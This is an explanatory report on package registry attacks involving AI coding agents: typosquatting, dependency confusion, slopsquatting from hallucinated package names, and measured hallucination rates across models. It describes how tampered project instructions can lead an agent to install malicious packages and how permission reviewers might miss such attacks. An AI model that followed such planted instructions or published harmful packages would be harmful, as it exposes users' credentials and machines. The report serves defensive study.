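# AI agents and package registry attacks: evidence on agents as attackers and as victims

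## How packages are found and installed, and where agents come in

A package registry attack is an attempt to run harmful code on other people's computers through a package registry, a public site where programmers download ready-made software. The best-known registries are PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and RubyGems for Ruby. Almost anyone can open an account and publish a package there, and nobody has to approve it before others can download it. Attackers have exploited this openness for years, mostly by getting people to install the wrong package. AI agents now choose and install packages too, and sometimes publish them, often with no person checking each step, so they can fall for these attacks or carry them out.

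### From a name to running code

Suppose a programmer wants to draw charts and has heard of a package called `plotwell`. (This name and the similar ones below are made up.) The project has a text file, in Python usually `requirements.txt`, that lists the packages it needs. The programmer adds a line containing `plotwell` and perhaps a condition such as "version 2.0 or later". The line normally doesn't give the package's author or the address of the server that should supply it. The programmer then types a short command, and a package manager finds and installs the package. The standard package manager for Python is pip, and the one for JavaScript is npm, which shares its name with the registry.

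According to pip's documentation, an install has four stages. Pip reads the requirements, works out exactly what to install, builds whatever needs building, and puts the results in place. Most of the trouble starts in the second stage, when pip consults an index, a server that lists packages and their files, and takes the latest version of `plotwell` that meets the programmer's conditions. The index is PyPI by default. Pip also fetches the packages that `plotwell` depends on, and their dependencies in turn. On npm, installing an average package means trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers, according to research by Zimmermann and colleagues that Bagmar and Saraf (2026) cite in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, a study of how coding agents install software.

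Many projects use more than one index. For example, a company may keep its private packages on its own server and take everything else from PyPI. When a project names extra indexes, pip checks them all without giving any of them priority and selects the best match by version number. If two indexes offer the same version, pip treats either copy as acceptable, on the assumption that different software would have a different version number.

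Harmful code in a package can always run when a project first loads the package, and sometimes it can run earlier, during installation. Python packages come as prebuilt files, which pip only has to unpack, or as source packages, which pip has to build on the user's machine by running code that the publisher supplied. According to pip's own security guidance, *Secure installs*, a default install therefore "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Users can avoid this by telling pip to refuse source packages.

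On npm, attackers usually ran their code through install scripts, small programs inside packages that npm ran automatically before, during or after installation. GitHub, which owns npm, ended that default in July 2026 with npm version 12 (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Scripts from a project's dependencies now run only if the project explicitly allows them. Several popular packages need their scripts for legitimate reasons, so projects can approve specific ones. The change removes an attacker's earliest opportunity to run code, but malicious code can still run later, when the project loads the package.

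A project can also record a hash, or digital fingerprint, for every file it expects, and pip will then reject any file that does not match. This catches a file that someone altered after the project recorded the hash. It cannot help a programmer who had the wrong package to begin with, because the recorded hash will match that package.

### Wrong names and wrong sources

Typosquatting is the oldest and simplest of the naming attacks. The attacker publishes a package under a name that is easily confused with a real one, such as `plotwel` or `plot-well`, and waits for people to mistype, misremember or wrongly guess the real name. For example, Python programmers load the library scikit-learn under the shorter name `sklearn`, and many assume that they should install it under that name too. Bagmar and Saraf report that a deprecated placeholder package called `sklearn` still draws about 1.7 million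 downloads a month. The placeholder is harmless and tells users to install scikit-learn instead, but its download count indicates roughly how much traffic a wrong name can attract.

Dependency confusion works even when programmers spell the package name correctly. A company might keep a private package, `acme-ledger`, on its own index without registering the name on PyPI, so an outsider can register it there. When the company's programmers ask for `acme-ledger`, pip finds a package with that name on both servers. If the outsider's package has the higher version number, pip installs it.

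*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change how Python's indexes and installers handle this problem, traces the attack to the lack of a single global list of Python package names. Each index has its own set of names, and the standard tools merge the sets as if they were one. Stufft's example is `torchtriton`, a package that the machine-learning project PyTorch kept on its own index, which it designed for use alongside PyPI. PyTorch had not claimed the name on PyPI, and in December 2022 an attacker claimed it. Bagmar and Saraf report that the malicious version stole environment variables and SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) from anyone who ran the standard install.

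One remedy is to stop merging indexes, but Stufft points out that users sometimes want them merged. Some indexes exist only to supply extra builds of packages whose names belong to PyPI. Astral's Python package manager, uv, stops by default at the first index that has the package, and Astral's *Package indexes* gives the prevention of dependency confusion as the reason. This protects `acme-ledger` as long as its owner's index comes first. It also places a lot of trust in whoever wrote the list of indexes. Because uv checks added indexes before PyPI, a hostile index slipped into a project's settings would take precedence over PyPI for every name it carried. Bagmar and Saraf test this case, in which the source is wrong rather than ambiguous, alongside dependency confusion.

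Slopsquatting exploits package hallucination, a mistake that only became common with language models. For example, a programmer asks a model how to turn charts into slides, and the model answers with code that uses `plotwell-slides`, a plausible package that nobody has published. Ordinarily this does no damage, because the package manager finds nothing under that name and reports an error. But if an attacker has noticed that models produce the name and has registered it, the package manager installs the attacker's package. The term combines "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, with typosquatting. Andrew Nesbitt credited it to Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, in an April 2025 definition that Simon Willison (2025) reposted.

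The resemblance to typosquatting is limited. A typosquatter can start from a list of popular packages and work out likely misspellings. A name invented by a model may resemble nothing on such a list, so a filter that looks for names similar to popular ones could let it through. The attacker also has to predict which names models will invent, and a name that one model produced once, for one user, is of little use.

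Taking over a genuine package is a different kind of attack. The attacker gains control of a maintainer's account, or of the automated system that builds releases, and publishes harmful code under the package's real name. This happened to Ultralytics, a Python project with 8.9 million downloads a month. Bagmar and Saraf describe how the attacker submitted what looked like a documentation change and used it to abuse the project's automated build, which then shipped releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. People who installed those releases had the right name and the right index, so checking names more carefully would not have protected them.

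### What a coding agent adds

A coding agent is a language model that reads files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. When asked to set up a project, it opens the README (the instruction file included with most projects), finds or writes the install command, and runs it. If the task requires a package that the instructions don't mention, the agent chooses one itself. It can then pass an invented package name directly to the package manager, whereas a person had to copy a chatbot's suggestion before it could be installed.

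The install also runs with the user's permissions. Bagmar and Saraf note that the agent inherits the developer's full working environment, including cloud credentials, settings for the version-control tool git, and API keys (the passwords programs use to reach online services). A harmful package an agent installs can usually reach whatever the developer could reach from the same session.

Bagmar and Saraf use the term "install gap" for the lack of any check on a package's authenticity, name or version between its mention in a project's documentation and when its code runs. The gap predates AI agents. The connection to the package index is authenticated, and a project can pin hashes, but nobody checks whether the package is the one the developer meant to get. In their view, the gap was survivable because a person about to press Enter might happen to notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar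 server address. An agent that approves its own commands removes that chance.

Asking a person for approval may not have offered much protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, would have blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had less to lose than on their own projects because they were working in an environment built for the study.

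Both figures are also hard to apply to package installs, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an install command with one wrong letter looks like any other. People might well do worse on it, and so might the automated reviewer. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but doubts that it could stop an attack in which a third-party package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second, malicious package. To a reviewer, that looks like an ordinary step in project setup.

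Permission settings like these belong to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) gives the broad definition programmers use, in which the harness is everything in an agent except the model. The same model can be cautious in one harness and careless in another. Settings also vary widely within a single harness. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running most commands. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode skips nearly all checks and is meant only for isolated machines. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode, while those on its Enterprise plan start in manual mode.

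Small design choices in a harness can determine whether anything checks a package before it is installed. In March 2026, when auto mode was new, Willison noticed that its default list of permitted commands included installing everything in a project's requirements file. He pointed out that this default would not have protected anyone from that morning's attack on the LiteLLM package. None of the four harnesses Bagmar and Saraf tested automatically verified package names, sources or versions before an install. When they ran the same model on an identical project in two of these harnesses, it caught an attack in one and usually missed it in the other. A claim that a model is vulnerable to package attacks is therefore incomplete without the name of the harness.

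### What a secure install would require

Bagmar and Saraf propose that every installed package should be authentic, intended and safe. An authentic package comes from a trusted index, not from a server the attacker controls. An intended package has a name that matches what the developer needs. They define "safe" narrowly, to mean that the requested version has no known, unpatched vulnerability.

A hostile index breaks the first property. Typosquatting and slopsquatting break the second. In slopsquatting, the package did not exist until an attacker made it, so the developer never needed it. The third property covers cases where the attacker publishes nothing and only gets the project to request an old, genuine release with a publicly disclosed flaw.

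Dependency confusion is harder to fit into this scheme. The malicious `torchtriton` came from PyPI, which almost every Python programmer trusts. To catch it, "trusted" has to mean the index that this particular package should come from, and a package manager has to be configured with that information. The scheme largely misses takeovers. An agent could verify all three properties of a hijacked release and still install it, because the release has the right name, comes from the right index, and has no reported problems in its first hours.

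In the cases so far, the agent is the victim. It invents a package name, follows instructions that someone has tampered with, or installs a genuine package at the wrong moment. But an agent with a registry account or a stored access token can also publish a package that harms whoever installs it, whether or not a person meant it to. On npm, certain tokens let an automated process publish without two-factor authentication, the second login step that normally involves a person. GitHub expects to end this around January 2027. After that, these tokens will only be able to prepare a release, which a person will have to approve before it becomes public.

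## Field studies of typosquatting and dependency confusion

People installed the wrong packages long before coding agents existed. Researchers have measured how often this happens by publishing harmless decoys on real registries, and they have studied attackers' habits by collecting reports of past attacks. The results are a baseline for judging agents, but some of the most quoted figures are less reliable than they seem.

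### Harmless lookalikes on live registries

In a widely cited experiment for his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher published packages under 214 misleading names on PyPI, npm and RubyGems between November 2015 and January 2016. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, an algorithm generated 166 of the names, covering every possible typo of two chosen package names. Tschacher picked the rest by guessing likely misspellings.

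Each package contained a small program that ran during installation. It sent basic facts about the computer, including whether the user had administrator rights, to a university server and displayed a warning that this was probably the wrong package. The server received 45,334 reports from 17,289 IP addresses.

Tschacher received requests from about 17,000 computers over roughly two months, but later authors often repeat the larger number. Bagmar and Saraf, for example, write that Tschacher measured 45,334 typosquat installations in two weeks. In a passage quoted in Nuclear Monster's *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016), Tschacher explains that 45,334 is a count of web requests, and that it exceeds the number of computers mainly because pip ran each package's setup file twice. Edge's *Typosquatting in package repositories* (2016) reports that the collection took roughly two months, in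 two phases. The number of computers is approximate because a whole office can share one IP address and one laptop can use several.

PyPI accounted for 15,221 of the addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. Edge suggests the gap may reflect the popularity of the registries or differences between their communities. It must also depend on which packages Tschacher chose to imitate. Edge reports that 43% of the installers had administrator rights, while Help Net Security says around half of installations did. A real attacker would have had full control of those machines.

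Tschacher's program also searched users' command histories for other wrong names they had tried. Some had asked for modules that already come with Python, and others had shortened the name of a real package. He registered some of these names for the second phase, with good results, though PyPI's operators asked him to stop reading the histories. The observed mistakes were a better source of names than guesses about typing. Slopsquatting also uses observed mistakes, but the attacker collects them from a model.

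The owners of the computers had not agreed to the experiment. Tschacher argued that only code running on strangers' machines could prove the danger of typosquatting. Very few people visited the page that explained the experiment, so most owners probably never noticed it.

Chris Partridge, who works in security, later ran a similar test with a single name. During a demonstration, Partridge typed `ntlk` three times in a row instead of `nltk`, a popular language-processing library. Partridge then registered the misspelling on PyPI with a package that stopped the installation and gave the correct name. Partridge reports in *Typosquatting NLTK on PyPI* that 10,938 IP addresses made 28,839 attempts to install it in about seven months, or roughly 135 a day.

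The real library had about two million downloads a week at the time, which works out to about one mistaken install for every 2,000 downloads. The human error rate must have been higher, because most downloads of `nltk` come from automated systems that read the name from a file and can't mistype it. Partridge's geographic data fit this explanation. The United States, where many cloud servers are, accounted for 86% of the real library's downloads but only 23% of the mistaken installs.

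Partridge counted installs instead of downloads because download statistics can be too low or too high. Mirrors, which are copies of a registry, distribute packages without reporting the downloads to PyPI, so some go uncounted. Security scanners inflate the count by downloading packages that nobody intends to use. The figure of 1.7 million monthly downloads for the `sklearn` placeholder has the same weakness. Counting installs doesn't fully exclude scanners, since 18% of Partridge's requests came from cloud and hosting companies, and some of those may have been scanners that ran the code.

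Neither experiment measured harm. A harmless package can't show what an attacker would have found on each machine, or whether security software would have blocked real malware. It can also stay on the registry much longer than malware would. Partridge's decoy lasted seven months, probably because few people objected to a helpful error message, whereas PyPI's maintainers responded within hours when Partridge reported malware. At 135 attempts a day, a malicious version removed after one day would have received a tiny fraction of the decoy's total attempts.

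### Private names on public registries

In February 2021, security researcher Alex Birsan published research demonstrating dependency confusion on a large scale. The research began when a colleague, Justin Gardner, showed him a file listing the packages a PayPal project used. Some of them weren't on the public npm registry because PayPal kept them on its own servers. Birsan wondered which copy PayPal's systems would install if somebody published a package with the same name on npm.

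Birsan looked for more private package names in code that companies had made public, then registered them on npm, PyPI and RubyGems under his real account, with a notice that the packages were for security research. When a company's system installed one, a script sent back enough information to identify the machine. Internal systems at more than 35 companies installed the packages, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Tesla, Yelp and Uber, according to a BleepingComputer article that Node Weekly linked to. All the companies he targeted had given permission, either through private agreements or bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. He earned over $130,000.

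Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) stresses that the man needed no stolen passwords, malware or access to the companies' networks. Several of the victims were among the world's largest technology companies, so it is hard to blame the problem on inexperienced programmers.

The experiment does not show how common the weakness was. There is no count of the companies he tried and failed to reach to compare with the 35 successes, and companies with bug bounty programs are not a random sample. The reports he received proved only that his code had run and could connect to the outside, not how much further an intruder could have gone.

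Microsoft paid Birsan $40,000, its highest bounty, but described the cause as a design flaw in package managers that users could address only by reconfiguring their tools. Dustin Ingram, a director of the Python Software Foundation who had spent an hour removing Birsan's packages from PyPI, argued that such tests burden volunteers while protecting only the companies that offer bounties.

The `torchtriton` attack came less than two years later, this time without permission. PyTorch (2022) warned everyone who had installed its nightly build with pip on Linux between December 25 and December 30. The nightly build is a test version with the newest code, and users of the stable version were safe. The malicious file did nothing during installation and ran only when a program loaded the Triton component, which PyTorch did not do by default. Bagmar and Saraf's statement that the attack stole data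 from anyone who ran the standard install is therefore too broad.

Where the file ran, it uploaded environment variables, SSH keys, git settings and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. PyTorch responded by renaming the package and registering a placeholder under the new name on PyPI, so that nobody could repeat the attack.

PyTorch said that PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes, but pip's documented rule gives no index priority. The practical result was the same, though a team that believed PyTorch's explanation might wrongly conclude that listing its own index first would make pip safe.

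The person who uploaded the package denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). Victims could not verify this, and anyone whose keys had been sent off the machine had to treat them as stolen. PyTorch's notice gives the dates of the attack but no number of victims, so the incident shows what dependency confusion can do but not how many people it typically affects.

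The setup that made it possible remains common. In June 2026 Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub for the option that adds a second package index and found it in more than 5,500 README files and 6,900 requirements files. They consider these order-of-magnitude estimates, partly because GitHub hosts many copies of the same project. The option is also safe in many cases, so these are not counts of vulnerable projects.

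### Which names attackers have used

*Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) studied package names that attackers had used, whereas an experiment with decoys can only test names that the researcher thought of. The team searched security advisories, research papers, company reports and news stories from 2016 onward and found 1,232 attacks that relied on a confusing package name. Five team members sorted samples of these by hand, revising the categories until they agreed almost perfectly, and then divided up the rest, ending with 13 categories.

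The table shows how many attacks fell into each category. Most counts are the sum of the attacks the team's detection rules caught and those they missed. The count for one-character differences is an estimate from what remains. Some attacks belong to more than one category. The example names are made up.

| How the name differs | Example | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hyphen or other separator changed | `plotwellcharts` for `plotwell-charts` | 741 |
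| Owner's prefix turned into part of the name | `acme-charts` for `@acme/charts` | 208 |
| One character different, with no better explanation | `plotwel` for `plotwell` | roughly 200 |
| Word added at the start or end | `python-plotwell` for `plotwell` | 30 |
| Word removed | `plotwell` for `plotwell-charts` | 11 |
| Similar-looking character | `pl0twell` for `plotwell` | 8 |
| Different grammatical form | `plotwell-charting` for `plotwell-charts` | 8 |
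| Words in a different order | `charts-plotwell` for `plotwell-charts` | 8 |
| Word with the same meaning | `plotwell-graphs` for `plotwell-charts` | 5 |
| Familiar brand or technology, no particular target | `acme-logger` | 5 |
| Familiar word with a different meaning | `plotwell-tables` for `plotwell-charts` | 4 |
| Same sound | `plotwell-chartz` for `plotwell-charts` | 4 |
| Regional spelling | `plotwell-colour` for `plotwell-color` | 2 |

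The top row largely reflects a single campaign against RubyGems, which produced 722 of the 1,232 attacks by generating names with altered separators. Seven campaigns, each with at least ten packages, together account for 1,077 attacks. The totals therefore mostly show what a few attackers chose to automate, and are weak evidence of which names fool people.

Neupane and colleagues use the data to argue that typing errors are only part of the problem. They count 82% of the attacks as relying on something other than a plain one-character difference. They report that this share falls to 43% without the RubyGems campaign, but that is inconsistent with the 82%, because removing the campaign's 722 attacks from both the numerator and the denominator leaves about 56%. Their sorting rules also lower the share of typos, because they counted a one-character change as a typo only if no other category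 fitted.

Despite these problems, other evidence supports the broader point. An earlier study of known attacks on PyPI, which LWN covered, counted 18 misspellings and 24 cases of other name confusion. Most of those 24 names differed from the real name by at least three characters. A programmer who misremembers a package's name can enter the wrong one without making a typo. Some of the coding agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested also had trouble with changed separators, although the agents corrected obvious misspellings almost every time.

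Only five of the attacks used a familiar term without imitating a particular package. These are the closest to slopsquatting, so past attacks on people provide little evidence of how often invented names would work.

All of these attacks had been noticed and published. To look for others, Neupane and colleagues applied most of their categories to the names of about 1.8 million npm packages from April 2022, and found 210,741 little-used packages with names similar to those of popular ones. Databases of known malware contained 168 of these packages (0.08%), and 0.027% of a comparison group of 150,000 packages. Packages with confusing names were about three times as likely to be known malware, but more than 99.9% of them had no record of being malicious, though some could be undetected attacks. The comparison is also slightly circular, because some of the attacks used to develop the categories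 came from one of the databases.

More recently, *TypoSmart* (2025) reported that one firm confirmed 630 attacks while using the paper's detector for confusing names in production. The detector's developers later renamed it ConfuGuard. The count covers only attacks that relied on a confusing name and that one firm found with one tool, so it leaves out hijacked packages. Neupane and colleagues gathered their 1,232 attacks from many sources over six years, so comparing the two counts can't show whether attacks are increasing.

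### How far one bad package can spread

If the maintainer of a popular package mistakenly lists a malicious lookalike as a dependency, everyone who installs the popular package gets the lookalike too. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) examined how much damage this could do and found that an average npm install means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

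A study of npm's public records mapped the dependencies among 676,539 packages as of April 2018. The average package depended directly on 2.8 others and, counting indirect dependencies, on about 80 in total. These averages give unused packages the same weight as packages with millions of users. The most popular packages relied on about 20 maintainers each, half the average for all packages.

The map also showed that the risk was concentrated. The five packages with the greatest reach each had more than 134,000 direct or indirect dependents. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could affect over half the registry. In 2018 an attacker persuaded the maintainer of `event-stream` to hand over publishing rights and used them to spread malicious code. `event-stream` reached 5,466 other packages, and Zimmermann and colleagues found 1,165 packages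 with at least as much reach.

These figures describe potential damage, because a malicious release doesn't immediately reach every dependent package. Many projects lock their dependencies to particular versions, and registries may remove the release first. The data are also old. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists 4.27 million npm packages, more than six times as many as in 2018, so the averages of 79 and 39 should not be treated as current.

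Confusing package names are only one way to get malicious code into open-source software. In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) reviewed 183 scientific works, along with blog posts and incident reports. They identified 107 ways and linked them to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. A later version by Ladisa (2023), in *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, lists 117.

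The taxonomy has three main branches. An attacker can create a new malicious package and promote it, imitate the name of a real package, or corrupt a real package somewhere between its source code and its users. Typosquatting belongs to the second branch. Dependency confusion belongs to the third because it exploits how package managers choose between sources. The third branch is by far the largest, and most of it covers attacks that don't involve names, such as stealing maintainer accounts, compromising build systems and contributing malicious code.

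Of the 17 experts who reviewed the tree, 12 agreed that it was complete. It excludes attacks by a project's own maintainers, and the size of a branch doesn't indicate how often attackers use its methods. The resources an attack requires may be a better guide to how common it is. Ladisa and colleagues describe name confusion as requiring relatively few, because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the real project or its accounts.

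## Experiments on how often models invent package names

Slopsquatting works only if models invent package names fairly often and keep inventing the same ones. In most experiments on this, researchers give a model thousands of programming questions, extract the package names from its answers, and count a name as invented if it isn't in a registry. Published rates range from under 4% to over 50%. Some of that range reflects differences between models, but a lot of it comes from differences in what the researchers asked and how they counted.

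### Two ways to count

The mention-level rate is the share of package references that name a package that doesn't exist. The generation-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. Suppose a model answers 10 questions and names 20 packages, two of which don't exist. Its mention-level rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. Its generation-level rate is 20% if the two invented names appear in different answers, and 10% if they appear in the same answer.

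Answers that name no packages lower only the generation-level rate. If the model answers ten more questions without naming a package, that rate halves, while the mention-level rate stays at 10%. The mention-level rate shows how far to trust a suggested name, and the generation-level rate shows how often a user will encounter an invented one.

Mention-level rates also give extra weight to long lists. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small open models, which anyone can download and run. When asked about the programming language Rust, one model suggested about 11 packages per question, and 63% of its suggestions were invented. The average of its rates for each question was only 40%, because the longest lists contained a disproportionate share of the inventions.

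### The 2024 baseline

Later researchers usually compare their results with those in *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The team tested 16 models in Python and 14 of them in JavaScript. Each test used 19,200 questions, and together the tests produced 576,000 code samples. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

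Spracklen and colleagues took package names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They got the rest by asking the same model two more questions, first which packages the code needed and then which packages would help with the original problem. They did not rely on import statements because Python code can import a package under a different name from the one on PyPI, as when `scikit-learn` is imported as `sklearn`. They compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm on January 10, 2024.

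The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Counting repeated names once, there were 205,474 invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate. The paper reports it as 3.59% overall, but its detailed results give 3.59% for Python and 4.00% for JavaScript.

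To see how often names recur, the team took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker could tell the two groups apart by repeating a question a few times. The 43% may be somewhat high for everyday use, where most models run with more randomness. In the main experiment, the models answered the questions about packages with randomness set close to zero, and the paper doesn't give a different setting for the repeat test.

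Different models mostly invented different names, and 81% of the distinct names each appeared in only one model's output. An attacker who studied one model would therefore have learned little about the names the others invented.

Spracklen and colleagues found that GPT models invented package names at rates four to six times lower than Bar Lanyado had found for the same models in an earlier test. Lanyado had asked several models 2,500 questions covering five programming platforms, as Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

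### The 2026 replication

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026), an independent researcher, put the Spracklen questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov then checked the names against the live registries in November and published corrected results. A name counted as invented only if no package with that name existed when the model produced it. To confirm that a package was missing, Churilov used two separate lookups and repeated both at least 12 hours later.

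| Model | Mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented name | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
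| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level rate and the lowest generation-level rate. Nearly a third of its answers contained no usable code, so they could not contain an invented package. Churilov calls such answers refusals, but they include blank replies and the reply "none", so the model was not necessarily objecting to the question. All five models have lower generation-level rates than mention-level rates because they named fewer than one package per answer on average. Based on Churilov's counts, GPT-5.4-mini named about one package for every two answers.

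The differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini at the mention level are not statistically significant. Haiku did better than Sonnet, although smaller models in a family often do worse. Churilov first attributed this to Haiku running with extended thinking, but withdrew the explanation after finding that neither model had used it.

The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. However, outsiders can't register four of the npm names, because their prefix, `@ember/`, belongs to the organization behind the Ember framework.

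Most invented names were less widespread, and any two models shared an average of about 22% of their combined invented names. The shared names are a greater concern than that average suggests, because they come up much more often than the rest. However, outsiders registered only about 1% of all the invented names within six months.

### Real packages counted as invented

Many pages still quote Churilov's earlier results, 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions and 127 shared names, which the November version replaces. A conference page from OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source security, still has them. A security company's article, *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), repeats the figure of 127 names and adds that 53 of them were still unregistered in April. Churilov no longer estimates how many names an outsider could register.

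The earlier versions used package lists from 2025, so they counted some newer packages as invented. They also counted import names as package names, which was the largest source of error for every model. The corrections reduced Haiku's count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. Churilov also removed 26 names from the shared list because the models had used them only in correct import statements. He could not reproduce the original count of 127, since the old method gave 139 on the stored data.

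Some errors probably remain. Churilov used a list of about 1,157 common import names to recognize them, so rarer ones still count as invented. A name also stays in the count if any model used it even once in an install command. This makes sense for measuring risk, because the command would install whatever an attacker had published under that name, but correct import statements with the same name may still count as errors.

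Python's standard library causes a similar problem. Its modules, such as `os` and `math`, come with the language and don't appear on PyPI, so they can be miscounted as invented. Djire and colleagues found that this error raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% under default settings, and by as much as 9.4 percentage points with one of the methods they tested. Churilov found no such cases among the candidate names. The size of the correction therefore depends on how researchers collect the names, so they can't subtract one study's correction from another study's results.

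Small errors in a script can greatly change the results. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a small Llama model with a detector for suspicious packages. With the first version of the script, the model still produced flagged names after its retry on 79% of questions. The share fell to 57% once the script stopped treating ordinary English words and abbreviations in the code as packages, and to 30% after a further update that mainly dealt with import names. The three versions ran on small, overlapping sets of questions, so the exact drops are uncertain.

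Registry checks can also miss bad suggestions. About half the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged existed on PyPI but looked suspicious, for example because the package had few maintainers. The usual design counts these names as correct, even if the package has nothing to do with the task. It would also count a malicious package as correct if an attacker had registered the name before the researchers made their list. Spracklen and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound.

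*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that 16% to 27% of package references were invented. These rates reflect broken code more than exposure to slopsquatting, and the same percentage can mean something different in another language. About 45% of the invented names were real parts of Rust's standard library or of other packages, which the code referred to incorrectly. A wrong name in Rust code also doesn't install anything by itself, because Rust downloads a package only if the project's settings file lists it.

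### How the question changes the rate

The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of model. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) tested four models on the same programming questions, worded in several ways. GPT-4o-mini invented 8.36% of the packages it named when given the original Python questions, and 37.09% when the prompt also asked it to provide a package. Averaged over all the wordings and five programming languages, the four models' rates ranged from 33% to 53%. These averages are high partly because PHP package names have two parts and the models often gave only one.

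Misleading questions have an even stronger effect. Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their prompts, which raised the rate by up to 45 percentage points. For most types of routine task, Raj and Sahu's model had trouble with 10% or fewer of the tasks, but it had trouble with 73% of the questions written to elicit invented packages. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would get an invented name.

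In *Importing Phantoms* (2025), Krishna and colleagues also found that the prompt affected how often models invented package names. According to Djire and colleagues, the rates in that study varied with the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the prompt was. Churilov describes the rates as comparable to those of other studies.

Li and Gao checked for invented packages in links to content delivery networks as well as in install commands. These networks host copies of files, including files from npm packages, and web pages can load JavaScript through links to them. If a model writes a link to a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish the package on npm, and the network will deliver the attacker's code to the page without anyone installing anything. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 invented packages in such links per model, a small number given that each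 model received more than 400,000 prompts.

The models also made up other components. Between 2% and 3% of the web domains in their code were unregistered or had expired, and 6% to 18% of the GitHub accounts didn't exist. The models did worst with plugins for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. Between 70% and 96% of the plugins they recommended didn't exist. The danger is smaller than that percentage suggests, because an attacker could take only 15% to 35% of the accounts behind the missing plugins.

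### Comparing 2026 with 2024

Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, but the comparison is weakened by differences in how the two studies collected package names. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking models for a list. One of their follow-up questions told the model to begin its reply with the name of a package. Some Stack Overflow questions don't need a package, so this instruction may have led models to invent one, much as Li and Gao's wording did.

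The results from the two sets of questions support this suspicion. In 29 of Spracklen's 30 tests, models invented package names at a higher rate on the Stack Overflow questions than on those written by a language model. All five of Churilov's models showed the opposite pattern on the same questions, so either the newer models fail in a different way or the change in method reversed the result.

The method may have mattered less for the GPT models. When GPT-4 Turbo included Python install commands without being asked, 3.77% of the packages in them were invented, close to its overall Python rate of 3.59%. But those commands contained only 1,381 packages, and in JavaScript the rate in install commands was more than twice the overall rate.

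Churilov also compares GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone with the newer models' rates for Python and JavaScript combined. GPT-4 Turbo's combined rate was about 3.8%, slightly higher than Haiku's 3.63%. All five newer models invented package names more often than GPT-4 Turbo in Python and less often in JavaScript. Because the methods differed, these figures can't settle whether models have improved.

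The gap between open and commercial models has narrowed more clearly, since DeepSeek V3.2 is open and Churilov tested it in the same way as the other four. But DeepSeek is far larger than any open model in the 2024 study, and the eight small open models that Djire and colleagues tested still had overall rates of 16% to 48%. Churilov's results may therefore not apply to people who run a small model on their own computer.

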